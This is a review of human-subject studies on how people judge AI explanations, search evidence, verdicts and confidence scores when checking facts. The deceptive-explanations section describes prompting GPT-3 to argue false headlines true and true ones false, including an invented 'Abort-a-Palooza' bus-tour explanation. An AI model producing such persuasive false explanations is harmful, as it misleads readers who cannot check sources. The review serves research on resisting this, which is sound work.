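People who can't check what an explanation says may judge it by how it looks. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could tell from an explanation whether the model's answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

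The researchers scored the models' confidence and people's confidence in the models' answers by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's scored about 0.59 or 0.60 with all three models. So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

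A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

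People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The model was right on about 50% of all the questions, so people tended to disagree with it when it was more likely to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to choose a better answer.

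Models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a reader who takes good writing as a sign of accuracy will trust wrong answers as much as right ones. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this by varying how fluently the explanations read.

### Arguments about common sense

Lack of knowledge can't be the only cause, because arguments also sway people on everyday matters. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about general matters, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, the researchers took the right answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each. People read one or both arguments about an answer, then rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers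 compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, social situations | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 |
| Wrong, social situations | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| Right, general matters | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 |
| Wrong, general matters | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes people question whether it is obvious. When every answer had a supporting argument, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers therefore shrank, from 1.77 to 1.03 points on social situations and from 1.94 to 1.05 on general matters.

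Arguments against a right answer had the largest effect, lowering its rating by more than a point. For the talk radio question, GPT-4o argued against "bedroom" by pointing out that many people share bedrooms. This is a fair point, and it shows a limit of the experiment. Plausibility depends on circumstances, so people can reasonably change a rating when an argument mentions a new one, whereas a factual claim is true or false whatever anyone argues. The evidence that supporting arguments change ratings is also weaker for social situations, where the overall shift narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069).

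The length of an argument was almost unrelated to how far ratings moved. This seems to conflict with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, but they compared explanations of nine words with ones of more than a hundred. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments here from similar instructions, so their lengths probably varied much less. People may also pay less attention to length when they understand the subject.

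### Deliberately deceptive explanations

A wrong explanation usually comes with a wrong verdict, and either could mislead people. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects. Each of 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise the rating. Of these people, 289 saw only a label of true or false, and the other 300 also saw an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was wrong.

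The researchers generated deceptive explanations by having GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" for false headlines and "This is FALSE because" for true ones. They kept explanations that were relevant and not repetitive. An earlier version of the paper (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a false headline saying that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Such details make a text sound like reporting, and a reader can't check them without leaving the page.

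| Feedback | Change in belief, false headlines | Change in belief, true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change from adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The figures are points on the five-point scale. Judging by the variables in the analysis, the first row compares wrong labels with correct ones, so it doesn't measure how far people moved from their first rating. All four effects are statistically significant. The explanation made the deception worse, but the wrong label accounts for about 70% of the total effect on both kinds of headline.

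Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing people's ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 points more on false ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings tend to be right, deceptive explanations will produce larger changes even if they are no more convincing.

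People who tend to think twice were not clearly better protected against deceptive feedback. The researchers gave participants a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting but wrong answer, and scores were not significantly related to how strongly the feedback affected people.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

An explanation can also do harm when the AI's answer is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, twelve with whatever support their group received, and six more alone. One group of 40 had no AI support, and another saw only the AI's answers, which were always correct. The other two groups also saw explanations by GPT-4o, which were correct for one group and incorrect for the other. The incorrect explanations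 attributed features visible in the photograph to the wrong style.

People given incorrect explanations did worse with the AI's help, even though they could have scored 100% by copying its answers. They also did worse when they later worked alone, and gave poorer descriptions of the styles. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, in which people learned the wrong way to tell the styles apart.

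*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cautions that results like these may reflect a loss of trust in the AI rather than a loss of understanding. Lost trust could explain the errors people made with the AI's help, since a reader who notices a faulty explanation may reject the correct answer that comes with it. It is less likely to explain the later errors, because people no longer had AI advice when they made them.

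In fact verification, measuring only how accurately people judge claims can therefore understate the harm from wrong explanations. A verifier may correctly mark a claim as false for a reason the model made up, then apply that reason to the next claim on the same subject.

### The effect of expertise

People who know a subject can compare an explanation with what they already know. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate, particularly the non-experts.

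Schmitt and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with 406 crowdworkers and with journalists. According to Spitzer and colleagues' summary, written explanations improved non-experts' performance, but other aids, such as highlighted words, could lead to overreliance. A written explanation can supply background that a journalist may already have, so it can help non-experts more, but it can also mislead them more if the background is false.

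In the headline experiment, people who rated their knowledge of a topic more highly were more likely to believe false headlines after reading deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason, but they didn't test what people actually knew.

### Contradictions as a warning sign

Without a source, a reader's best clue that an explanation is wrong is that its parts contradict each other or don't support its conclusion. Contradictions were the most common reason people gave for overruling ChatGPT when they had only its explanation. In the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues sorted the deceptive explanations by whether the conclusion would follow if the stated reasons were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the conclusion would not follow.

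It is less clear that people recognized the bad logic. For true headlines, the estimated effect of invalid logic on belief was also negative, at −0.31 points, though not statistically significant. Deceptive explanations of true headlines are meant to lower belief, so a negative effect would mean that the illogical ones worked slightly better. Perhaps an illogical explanation makes people doubt the headline whether the AI argues for or against it.

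Both experiments used early models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and readers will probably find fewer such clues as models write more consistently. A developer can remove contradictions by comparing parts of a text, but removing false statements requires knowing the facts. The remaining errors are then more likely to resemble the Einstein example, in which one false detail fits with everything else. Training that rewards models for convincing people could add to the problem.

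Suppose that a share *k* of wrong explanations contain a visible contradiction, and that readers catch these errors at rate *h* and all other errors at rate *g*. Their accuracy on model-wrong claims is

w = k·h + (1 − k)·g

In an invented example, readers catch 70% of the wrong explanations that contradict themselves (*h*) and 20% of those that don't (*g*). They then catch 40% of all errors if 40% of wrong explanations contradict themselves, but only 25% if 10% do. Even at the lower rate, they can miss fewer errors overall if the model is wrong less often. If the model is right on 78% of claims and readers catch 40% of its errors, they miss errors on about 13% of all claims. If it is right on 95% and they catch 25%, they miss errors on about 4%. Catching more of the remaining errors requires a higher *g*, which depends on what readers already know and whether they can see a source.

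## Irrelevant, incomplete and misleading evidence

Readers who can see a source may still not get the evidence they need. The search may miss the passage that settles the claim, return passages that cover the topic without settling the claim, or draw on sources that repeat a false claim. If the search query was the model's own answer, the results will tend to resemble that answer whether or not it is right.

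### Missing passages

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, a reader needs three facts, each from a different passage: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a French city. The third passage is the easiest to miss because "France" is the only content word it shares with the claim. Without it, the reader knows where the founder was born but still can't judge the claim.

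In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten retrieved paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 163 of the 200 claims (81.5%), part of it for 23 and none of it for 14. ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 80.4% of the claims with full evidence and 67.6% of the others. When evidence was missing, people's accuracy also fell in every group that had an aid, and it fell sharply in the groups that saw the paragraphs, with or without an explanation. It did not fall in the group with no aid, which suggests that the claims with missing evidence were not simply harder.

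Missing evidence harms both aids because ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten retrieved paragraphs. It could fill a gap from memory, but it was far less accurate without the paragraphs. A careful reader can at least notice that the paragraphs lack a fact, whereas an explanation can hide the gap with a confident guess. Showing people the paragraphs and the explanation together doesn't solve the problem, since both lack the same fact, so an independent check would need a second search.

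Still, most of ChatGPT's errors had a cause other than missing evidence. The percentages imply that it gave 44 wrong verdicts, 32 of them with all the evidence in the prompt. If every claim had come with full evidence and ChatGPT had still been right on 80.4% of them, its overall accuracy would have risen by only about two percentage points. The gap between 80.4% accuracy with full evidence and 67.6% without it is also uncertain. Only 37 claims lacked full evidence, so the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

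Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two causes more carefully, though they tested only models. They ran 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a small open-weight model. When the system searched small collections of passages chosen for their relevance, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though it had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model itself reached no definite verdict, and in the other 18 the system's automatic checks overturned a definite verdict. A person who sees "not enough information" therefore can't assume that the passages lack the answer.

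When the same system had to search full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan and repeat its searches did not recover the loss.

### Passages that don't settle the claim

Sometimes no passage exists to settle the claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, discuss a false rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers took it up, nobody had a reason to publish that vaccine production would not kill sharks. A search could find that people harvest squalene, an oil, from sharks, which is true and relevant but doesn't show whether the vaccine needs it. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that COVID-19 vaccines contained squalene.

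Glockner and colleagues examined how the fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 claims that depended on things like doctored images.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning behind it was wrong | 35 |
| Found evidence that directly contradicts it | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
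| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

For the 49 claims in the first and third rows, fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. One of these claims was that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts. It was based on a misreading of tax legislation, but the text of that legislation is evidence against the claim only if the reader knows the claim was based on it.

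These results limit what we can conclude from retrieval recall, which is meaningful only if the evidence exists somewhere in the collection. It does for the claims in the GPT-3.5 experiment, because crowdworkers wrote them from Wikipedia, but it often doesn't for a new rumour. The 81.5% recall in that experiment is therefore probably much higher than a similar search would achieve on fresh misinformation. For a rumour about sharks, finding the post that started it would help more than retrieving more passages about sharks.

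### Sources that repeat a false claim

The passages in the two main experiments on retrieval came from Wikipedia or from the article under review, so readers had little reason to doubt them. But a search of the open web can return pages that repeat the false claim. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people check the news this way.

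In five experiments, US residents rated popular articles from mainstream and low-quality outlets as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. The researchers treated the most common rating among six professional fact-checkers as correct. In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched online before rating and another did not. In the other three, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again.

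| Experiment | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Break-even share of true articles (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | 44% |
| 2. Before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) | 77% |
| 3. Same articles as in 2, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | 58% |
| 4. Before and after searching, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) | 69% |
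| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15 | 42% |

In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. In the second, 17.6% of people who had rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was similar when people searched months later, by which time fact-checks might have appeared.

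Searching also increased belief in true articles, mainly those from low-quality outlets, so its overall effect depends on the mix. Let *t* be the share of articles that are true, *g* the increase in true articles rated true, and *b* the increase in false articles rated true. Searching improves judgments overall when

t·g > (1 − t)·b, or t > b / (g + b)

The last column of the table gives this threshold, counting "could not determine" as a correct response to a false article. People mostly read true news, so searching for information on every article they read would probably help on balance. But if they search only when an article looks suspicious, a larger share of the articles they check will be false.

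In the fifth experiment, a browser extension collected the top ten Google results each person saw, and the researchers looked up the news sites' reliability scores from NewsGuard, a service that rates news outlets. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose clearly among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable, but not among those who saw only highly reliable sites.

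The wording of the query had a large effect on the results. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results lowered these figures to 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 restrictions. Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned unreliable results 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it leads to the sites that do. Aslett and colleagues call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void.

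The researchers did not randomly assign people to good or bad results, so this part of the evidence is only a correlation. People with less digital skill, for example, were more likely to paste in the headline and may also be easier to mislead. The main result has weaknesses too. Experiments 2 to 4 had no group that rated the article twice without searching, so some people may have changed their answers for other reasons. Experiments 1 and 5 had separate groups, but the effect was not statistically significant in either when people rated the articles on a seven-point scale of truthfulness. The effect went in the same direction in all five experiments, which is more persuasive than any single result.

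Two later papers partly support the finding, though neither is an independent replication. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed the same data and found that how people searched affected their trust in a false article more than whether they searched did. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news in real time*, which shares an author with the original study, found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news.

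*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) found the opposite. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The subject alone can't explain the difference, since the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19. But the viewers rated the videos low to begin with, and people who already doubt a claim may search for reasons to reject it.

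Search results can also contradict each other. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned 3,180 claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 identified both supporting and opposing pages for 611 of them, about one in five. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that he had, but a BBC article contradicted it.

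A reader can resolve such a conflict by knowing which source to trust, but the people who labelled this dataset, CONFACT, judged this poorly. They rated only about 4% of the mainstream news sources as unreliable, while experts rated about 30% as unreliable.

Ge and colleagues then tested whether background information on the sources would help. Four language-processing researchers each judged 10 claims from a set of 20. They were right 49.45% of the time with no background, 50.34% with expert ratings of the sources, and 48.47% when AI-written descriptions filled the gaps in those ratings. Ge and colleagues concluded that expert ratings help and that AI-written descriptions mislead.

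The test is far too small to support either conclusion. If each person judged all ten of their claims in every condition, there were 40 judgments per condition. One judgment is then worth 2.5 points, which is more than any of the reported differences. The standard error of each figure is about 8 points, so the true accuracy in any condition could be anywhere from about 34% to 65%. The reported percentages aren't all multiples of 2.5, so they can't be simple shares of 40 judgments, and the paper doesn't explain how it averaged them. The most useful result is that these specialists often answered "unsure".

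### Searching with the model's own answer

Some systems write an answer first and then look for sources to attach to it. Such a system might wrongly write that Einstein was born in Munich, where his father and uncle founded an electrical company. A search for that whole sentence would favour pages about the family's years in Munich. Those pages could be accurate and still seem to confirm the wrong birthplace, because they mention Einstein, Munich and the company. A neutral query, such as "Where was Albert Einstein born?", is more likely to find the correct answer, Ulm.

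The risk is smaller when the search is limited to the right document. In the experiment on answers extracted from articles, the software also chose passages by their similarity to the model's answer, but every passage came from the article that contained the correct answer. People who saw these passages still caught most of the wrong answers.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) used the riskier method on the open web. Each of 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For one group, the software searched Google for ChatGPT's answer and attached one or five of the top results as citations. The researchers called these citations "valid", but the method finds pages that resemble the answer without checking that they support it. A second group saw random citations, taken from the results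 for earlier participants' questions, and a third saw none.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for differences between participants, "valid" citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, which left trust only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The paper states that even random citations increased trust, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

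Participants in the experiment checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. When people did this with random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the rating for answers without citations. Finding an irrelevant link didn't noticeably reduce their trust in later answers.

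Ding and colleagues did not record whether the answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether irrelevant citations make people less accurate. Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 directly vary the relevance of evidence, and those described here measured trust or tested only models. The best evidence on how missing passages affect human accuracy is still Si and colleagues' comparison, which is based on 37 claims that happened to lack evidence.

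### Judging without enough evidence

People who don't find what they need may guess, reject the claim, or accept it anyway. Some participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment wrote that they had to guess. People with three passages apparently rejected some of the correct extracted answers. The participant who found only a couple of Bee Gees tours still marked the claim of eleven tours as true. In the second news experiment, people who at first couldn't determine whether a false article was true were more likely to settle on "true" than on "false" after searching.

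Overall accuracy can hide these differences. If half the claims are true, guessing, rejecting everything and accepting everything all have an expected score of 50%. With a different mix, the same habit can be mistaken for skill or incompetence. Glockner and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact chose to check in 2021 were correct, so a person who rejected them all would have been right more than 90% of the time. The same person would have scored 30% on the extracted answers, 70% of which were right. Researchers can distinguish these habits by reporting accuracy separately for true and false claims and by letting people answer that the evidence is insufficient.

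Rejecting a claim for lack of support is sometimes reasonable, as it was for the five claims that fact-checkers refuted in this way. It depends on how likely the search was to find support. Let *s* be the chance of finding support if the claim is true, and *f* the chance of finding apparent support if it is false. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, then after a search that finds no support

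chance that the claim is true = (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (1 − f)]

If *f* is 5% and *s* is 90%, finding nothing lowers the chance that the claim is true from 50% to about 10%. If *s* is instead 30%, the chance falls only to 42%. The killing of half a million sharks would have made the news, so finding no report of it is strong evidence against the claim. Ten paragraphs could easily omit a band's total number of tours, so failing to find that number there is only weak evidence against a claim about it.

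Finding support for a claim is strong evidence that it is true only if searches rarely find support for false claims. Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and a search finds support for a share *s* of the true ones and *f* of the false ones. The chance that a supported claim is true is then *s* / (*s* + *f*). If *s* is 90%, this chance is about 95% when *f* is 5%, but only 60% when *f* is 60%, as it might be for rumours that many unreliable sites have copied. A reader who sees only the retrieved passages cannot directly tell which case applies.

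## Showing or withholding the AI's verdict and confidence

A model that searches for evidence usually produces a verdict on the claim too. A designer can show the verdict, with or without a confidence score, or hide it and let the verifier judge the claim from the evidence. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this choice by showing different groups of people different parts of the same model's output.

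### How the DeepMind assistant checks a sentence

The assistant is a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It takes one sentence from an AI-written answer and works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual statements. In the paper's example, a sentence about strawberries contains two: that they are a source of vitamin C, and that they provide a significant part of the recommended daily amount.
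2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each statement. Each query returns about five results, with a short snippet from each page.
3. It selects the most relevant quotes from the snippets, word for word.
4. It explains what the quotes show about each statement and rates the statement. For strawberries, one source puts an adult's daily need at 40 milligrams of vitamin C, and another lists 58.8 milligrams in 100 grams of the fruit.
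5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every statement in it is accurate.

The model runs 50 times on each sentence, and on average 33 of those runs are correctly formatted and count towards the verdict and the confidence score. If 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence as accurate, for example, the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. The score can't fall below 50% because there are only two possible ratings. Raters see only one of the runs that agree with the verdict. A second model picks that run by predicting which one people would prefer.

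The researchers ran the assistant on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users, and its verdicts were right on 87.7% of them. The main results concern the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 62% or less, because the researchers wanted people to check only what the assistant was unsure about. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

### Nine versions of the output

The output always has the same structure, so the researchers could remove parts of it without rewriting the rest. Two versions hid the model's conclusions. One showed only the search results, and the other added the selected quotes. Another two showed the overall verdict without any evidence, one with the confidence score and one without. Four versions showed the search results, quotes and reasoning, and differed in whether they included the verdicts and the confidence score. The ninth was a debate, which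 showed two outputs with arguments for opposite ratings.

A tenth group had no aid, but everyone in the experiment could search the web. The unaided group could therefore still find evidence, unlike the one in the GPT-3.5 experiment by Si and colleagues. The interface also warned raters in several places that the assistant's output could be misleading.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model-right | Model-wrong |
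|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 64% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 78% | about 53% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 58% |

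Figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's regression results and the accuracy formula. The paper gives the overall accuracy of unaided raters as 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The table uses 67.3% because it fits the split between sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

Search results with selected quotes were the only aid that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = .023). They helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made almost no difference, which suggests that the model's selection of quotes was useful.

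This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared nine aids with no aid and the p-value is not corrected for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction would require a p-value below about .006. Raters shown quotes did significantly better than those shown a debate or a verdict and confidence score, but not significantly better than those who also saw the model's reasoning. In a later wave with more practised raters, quotes no longer helped.

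The best aid also depends on how often the model is right. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts to the quotes gained about 7 points on sentences the model judged correctly and lost about 19 on those it judged incorrectly. The two aids would tie if the model were right on about 73% of sentences (19 / (7 + 19)). That is close to the tie points in the two earlier comparisons of passages and explanations. It also fits the researchers' observation that some other aids did better than quotes on sentences where the model was more confident.

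### Which versions caused overreliance

Three versions met Jain and colleagues' test for overreliance by significantly reducing accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong:

- the verdict with a confidence score (p = .042)
- quotes and reasoning with verdicts (p < .001)
- quotes and reasoning with verdicts and a confidence score (p < .001)

Neither the verdict alone nor the two versions that showed reasoning without verdicts met the test. The researchers concluded that raters over-rely on a verdict when it comes with other information from the model.

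However, in all three of these versions, people were also less accurate than with no aid on sentences the model got wrong, by an estimated 4 to 8 points. The largest drop was almost as large as the significant drop for the verdict with confidence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a verdict is harmful only when a confidence score appears beside it. Hiding the verdict may also do little if the reasoning is still shown, since the reasoning explains whether each statement is accurate.

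The finding that quotes did no harm is similarly uncertain. On sentences the model got wrong, raters with quotes scored 2.5 points higher than unaided raters, but the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points, so the data are also compatible with a true loss of 5 points.

The researchers concede that the quotes for these sentences were sound even though the AI's verdict was wrong, which may also explain why raters did well on them. To test whether quotes mislead people, researchers would have to judge the quality of the quotes and compare how raters do on sentences with good quotes and sentences with bad ones.

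The debate version took its arguments from the model's existing runs. On low-confidence sentences, at least 38% of the runs disagreed with the verdict, so the researchers could show the best run for each rating side by side, with no replies between them. The debate caused no significant overreliance, but it did not help raters on sentences the model had rated correctly, and overall accuracy was slightly, though not significantly, lower than with no aid (p = .37). Jain and colleagues note that the debate was twice as long as any other aid and that they had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters may have ignored the debate.

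In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but this offer did not significantly reduce overreliance among those who saw the reasoning and verdicts. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the model got wrong when they had the offer (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it, p = .049). Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. This may be because anyone willing to trace a path through a maze will find the mistake, while a motivated rater can read an argument about web sources carefully and still miss the error.

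Raters were slower with every aid than with none. They were slowest with search results alone, and also much slower with quotes. Hiding the verdict therefore improved accuracy partly because it left people with more work to do.

### ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines

An early experiment shows that verdicts can fail to help even when they contain useful information. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 on 2,159 people in the United States. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, people saw either no fact-check, ChatGPT's fact-check, a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check, or a fact-check by humans.

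| ChatGPT's judgment | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Fact-checks by humans raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks had no statistically significant effect (−4.5 points when people had to see them and −0.3 points when they were optional).

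Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them. These results come from an exploratory analysis of only four headlines in the first case and two in the second.

ChatGPT's judgments could have helped people much more than they did. Someone who believed every headline except those ChatGPT called false would have been right on 34 of 40, or 85%. This works because 13 of ChatGPT's 15 uncertain answers were about true headlines. ChatGPT often wrote that it had no information about the event, probably because its knowledge of recent news was limited. But readers didn't see its past answers, so they had no way to discover that an uncertain answer usually meant the headline was true.

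ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, and the human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. The two sources differed in their verdicts as well as in who wrote them, so the gain from human fact-checks doesn't show that people trust humans more than AI. DeVerna told PsyPost that the version of ChatGPT in the study was "now outdated". The experiment is still relevant to any model that is often unsure, but its figures do not describe current systems.

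When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened them were more likely to believe false headlines, including ones ChatGPT had correctly called false. This doesn't prove that the fact-checks misled them, because people may have opened fact-checks for headlines they already found believable.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in a series of experiments that people who could consult a language model withheld judgment less often, even when its advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them seek and follow the advice less and improved their answers. They also withheld judgment a little more often, but still much less than people without AI. In fact verification, AI advice could therefore lead people to mark a claim as true or false when the evidence is insufficient.

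### When a confidence score can help

To help people decide when to follow a verdict, a confidence score needs to be calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time. It also needs to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

A confidence score needs both to be calibrated and to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A model that is right on 80% of claims and shows "80%" beside every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help readers find the errors. If a model instead shows 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one, the scores separate them perfectly, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will accept every verdict.

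Even a good score is useful only in comparison with the person's own ability. Let *s* be a calibrated confidence score and *u* the chance that the person would judge this sort of claim correctly without the model. If the two make errors independently and disagree about a true-or-false claim, then

chance that the model is right = s·(1 − u) / [s·(1 − u) + (1 − s)·u]

When a person and the model disagree, the probability that the model is right is above 50% only if the verdict's score *s* is greater than the person's accuracy *u*. If a person who is right 67% of the time disagrees with a verdict that has a score of 95%, the model is right with a probability of about 90%. If the score is 60%, the probability is only about 42%, and the person should keep their own answer.

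The DeepMind score separated more reliable verdicts from less reliable ones. The reported totals imply that the model was right on about 92% of the sentences with scores above 62%, compared with 60.5% of the others. But the 280 sentences in the main analysis all had scores between 50% and 62%, so the score could do little to identify the errors among them. At most, raters could take these low scores as a reason to trust their own judgment.

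Raters did not clearly follow that advice. When the model was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a low confidence score did worse than unaided people. Adding the score to the quotes, reasoning and verdicts made little difference. One possible reason is that raters take a score of 60% as support for the verdict. To see it as a warning, they need to know that they would be right more than 60% of the time without the model.

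### How people respond to confidence

People pay attention to confidence scores even when the scores are uninformative. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's prediction 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was lower. The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty predictions were no more likely to be right than low-certainty ones.

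This was not unreasonable, because the participants had no way of knowing that the score was uninformative. They also used 73.4% of correct predictions and 35.7% of incorrect ones, a much larger gap than the one between high-certainty and low-certainty predictions. They reported using the evidence documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%.

The scores in this experiment could also be hard to interpret. One display showed a verdict of "false" for a claim about windmills, with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated this score from a measure of how evenly the model's probabilities were spread between "true" and "false", so it was not the chance that the verdict was right. A reader who took it as that chance would conclude that the claim was more likely to be true than false.

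People were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's displayed certainty was high, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reports further results from the same experiment. The difference was small but statistically significant, at about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

A single sentence of confidence or doubt can also affect whether people accept an AI's answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people each check an AI's answers to six factual questions, along with its reasoning. The reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, a statement of doubt, or neither. People accepted 96% of answers when the statement was confident, 91% when there was none and 84% when it was doubtful.

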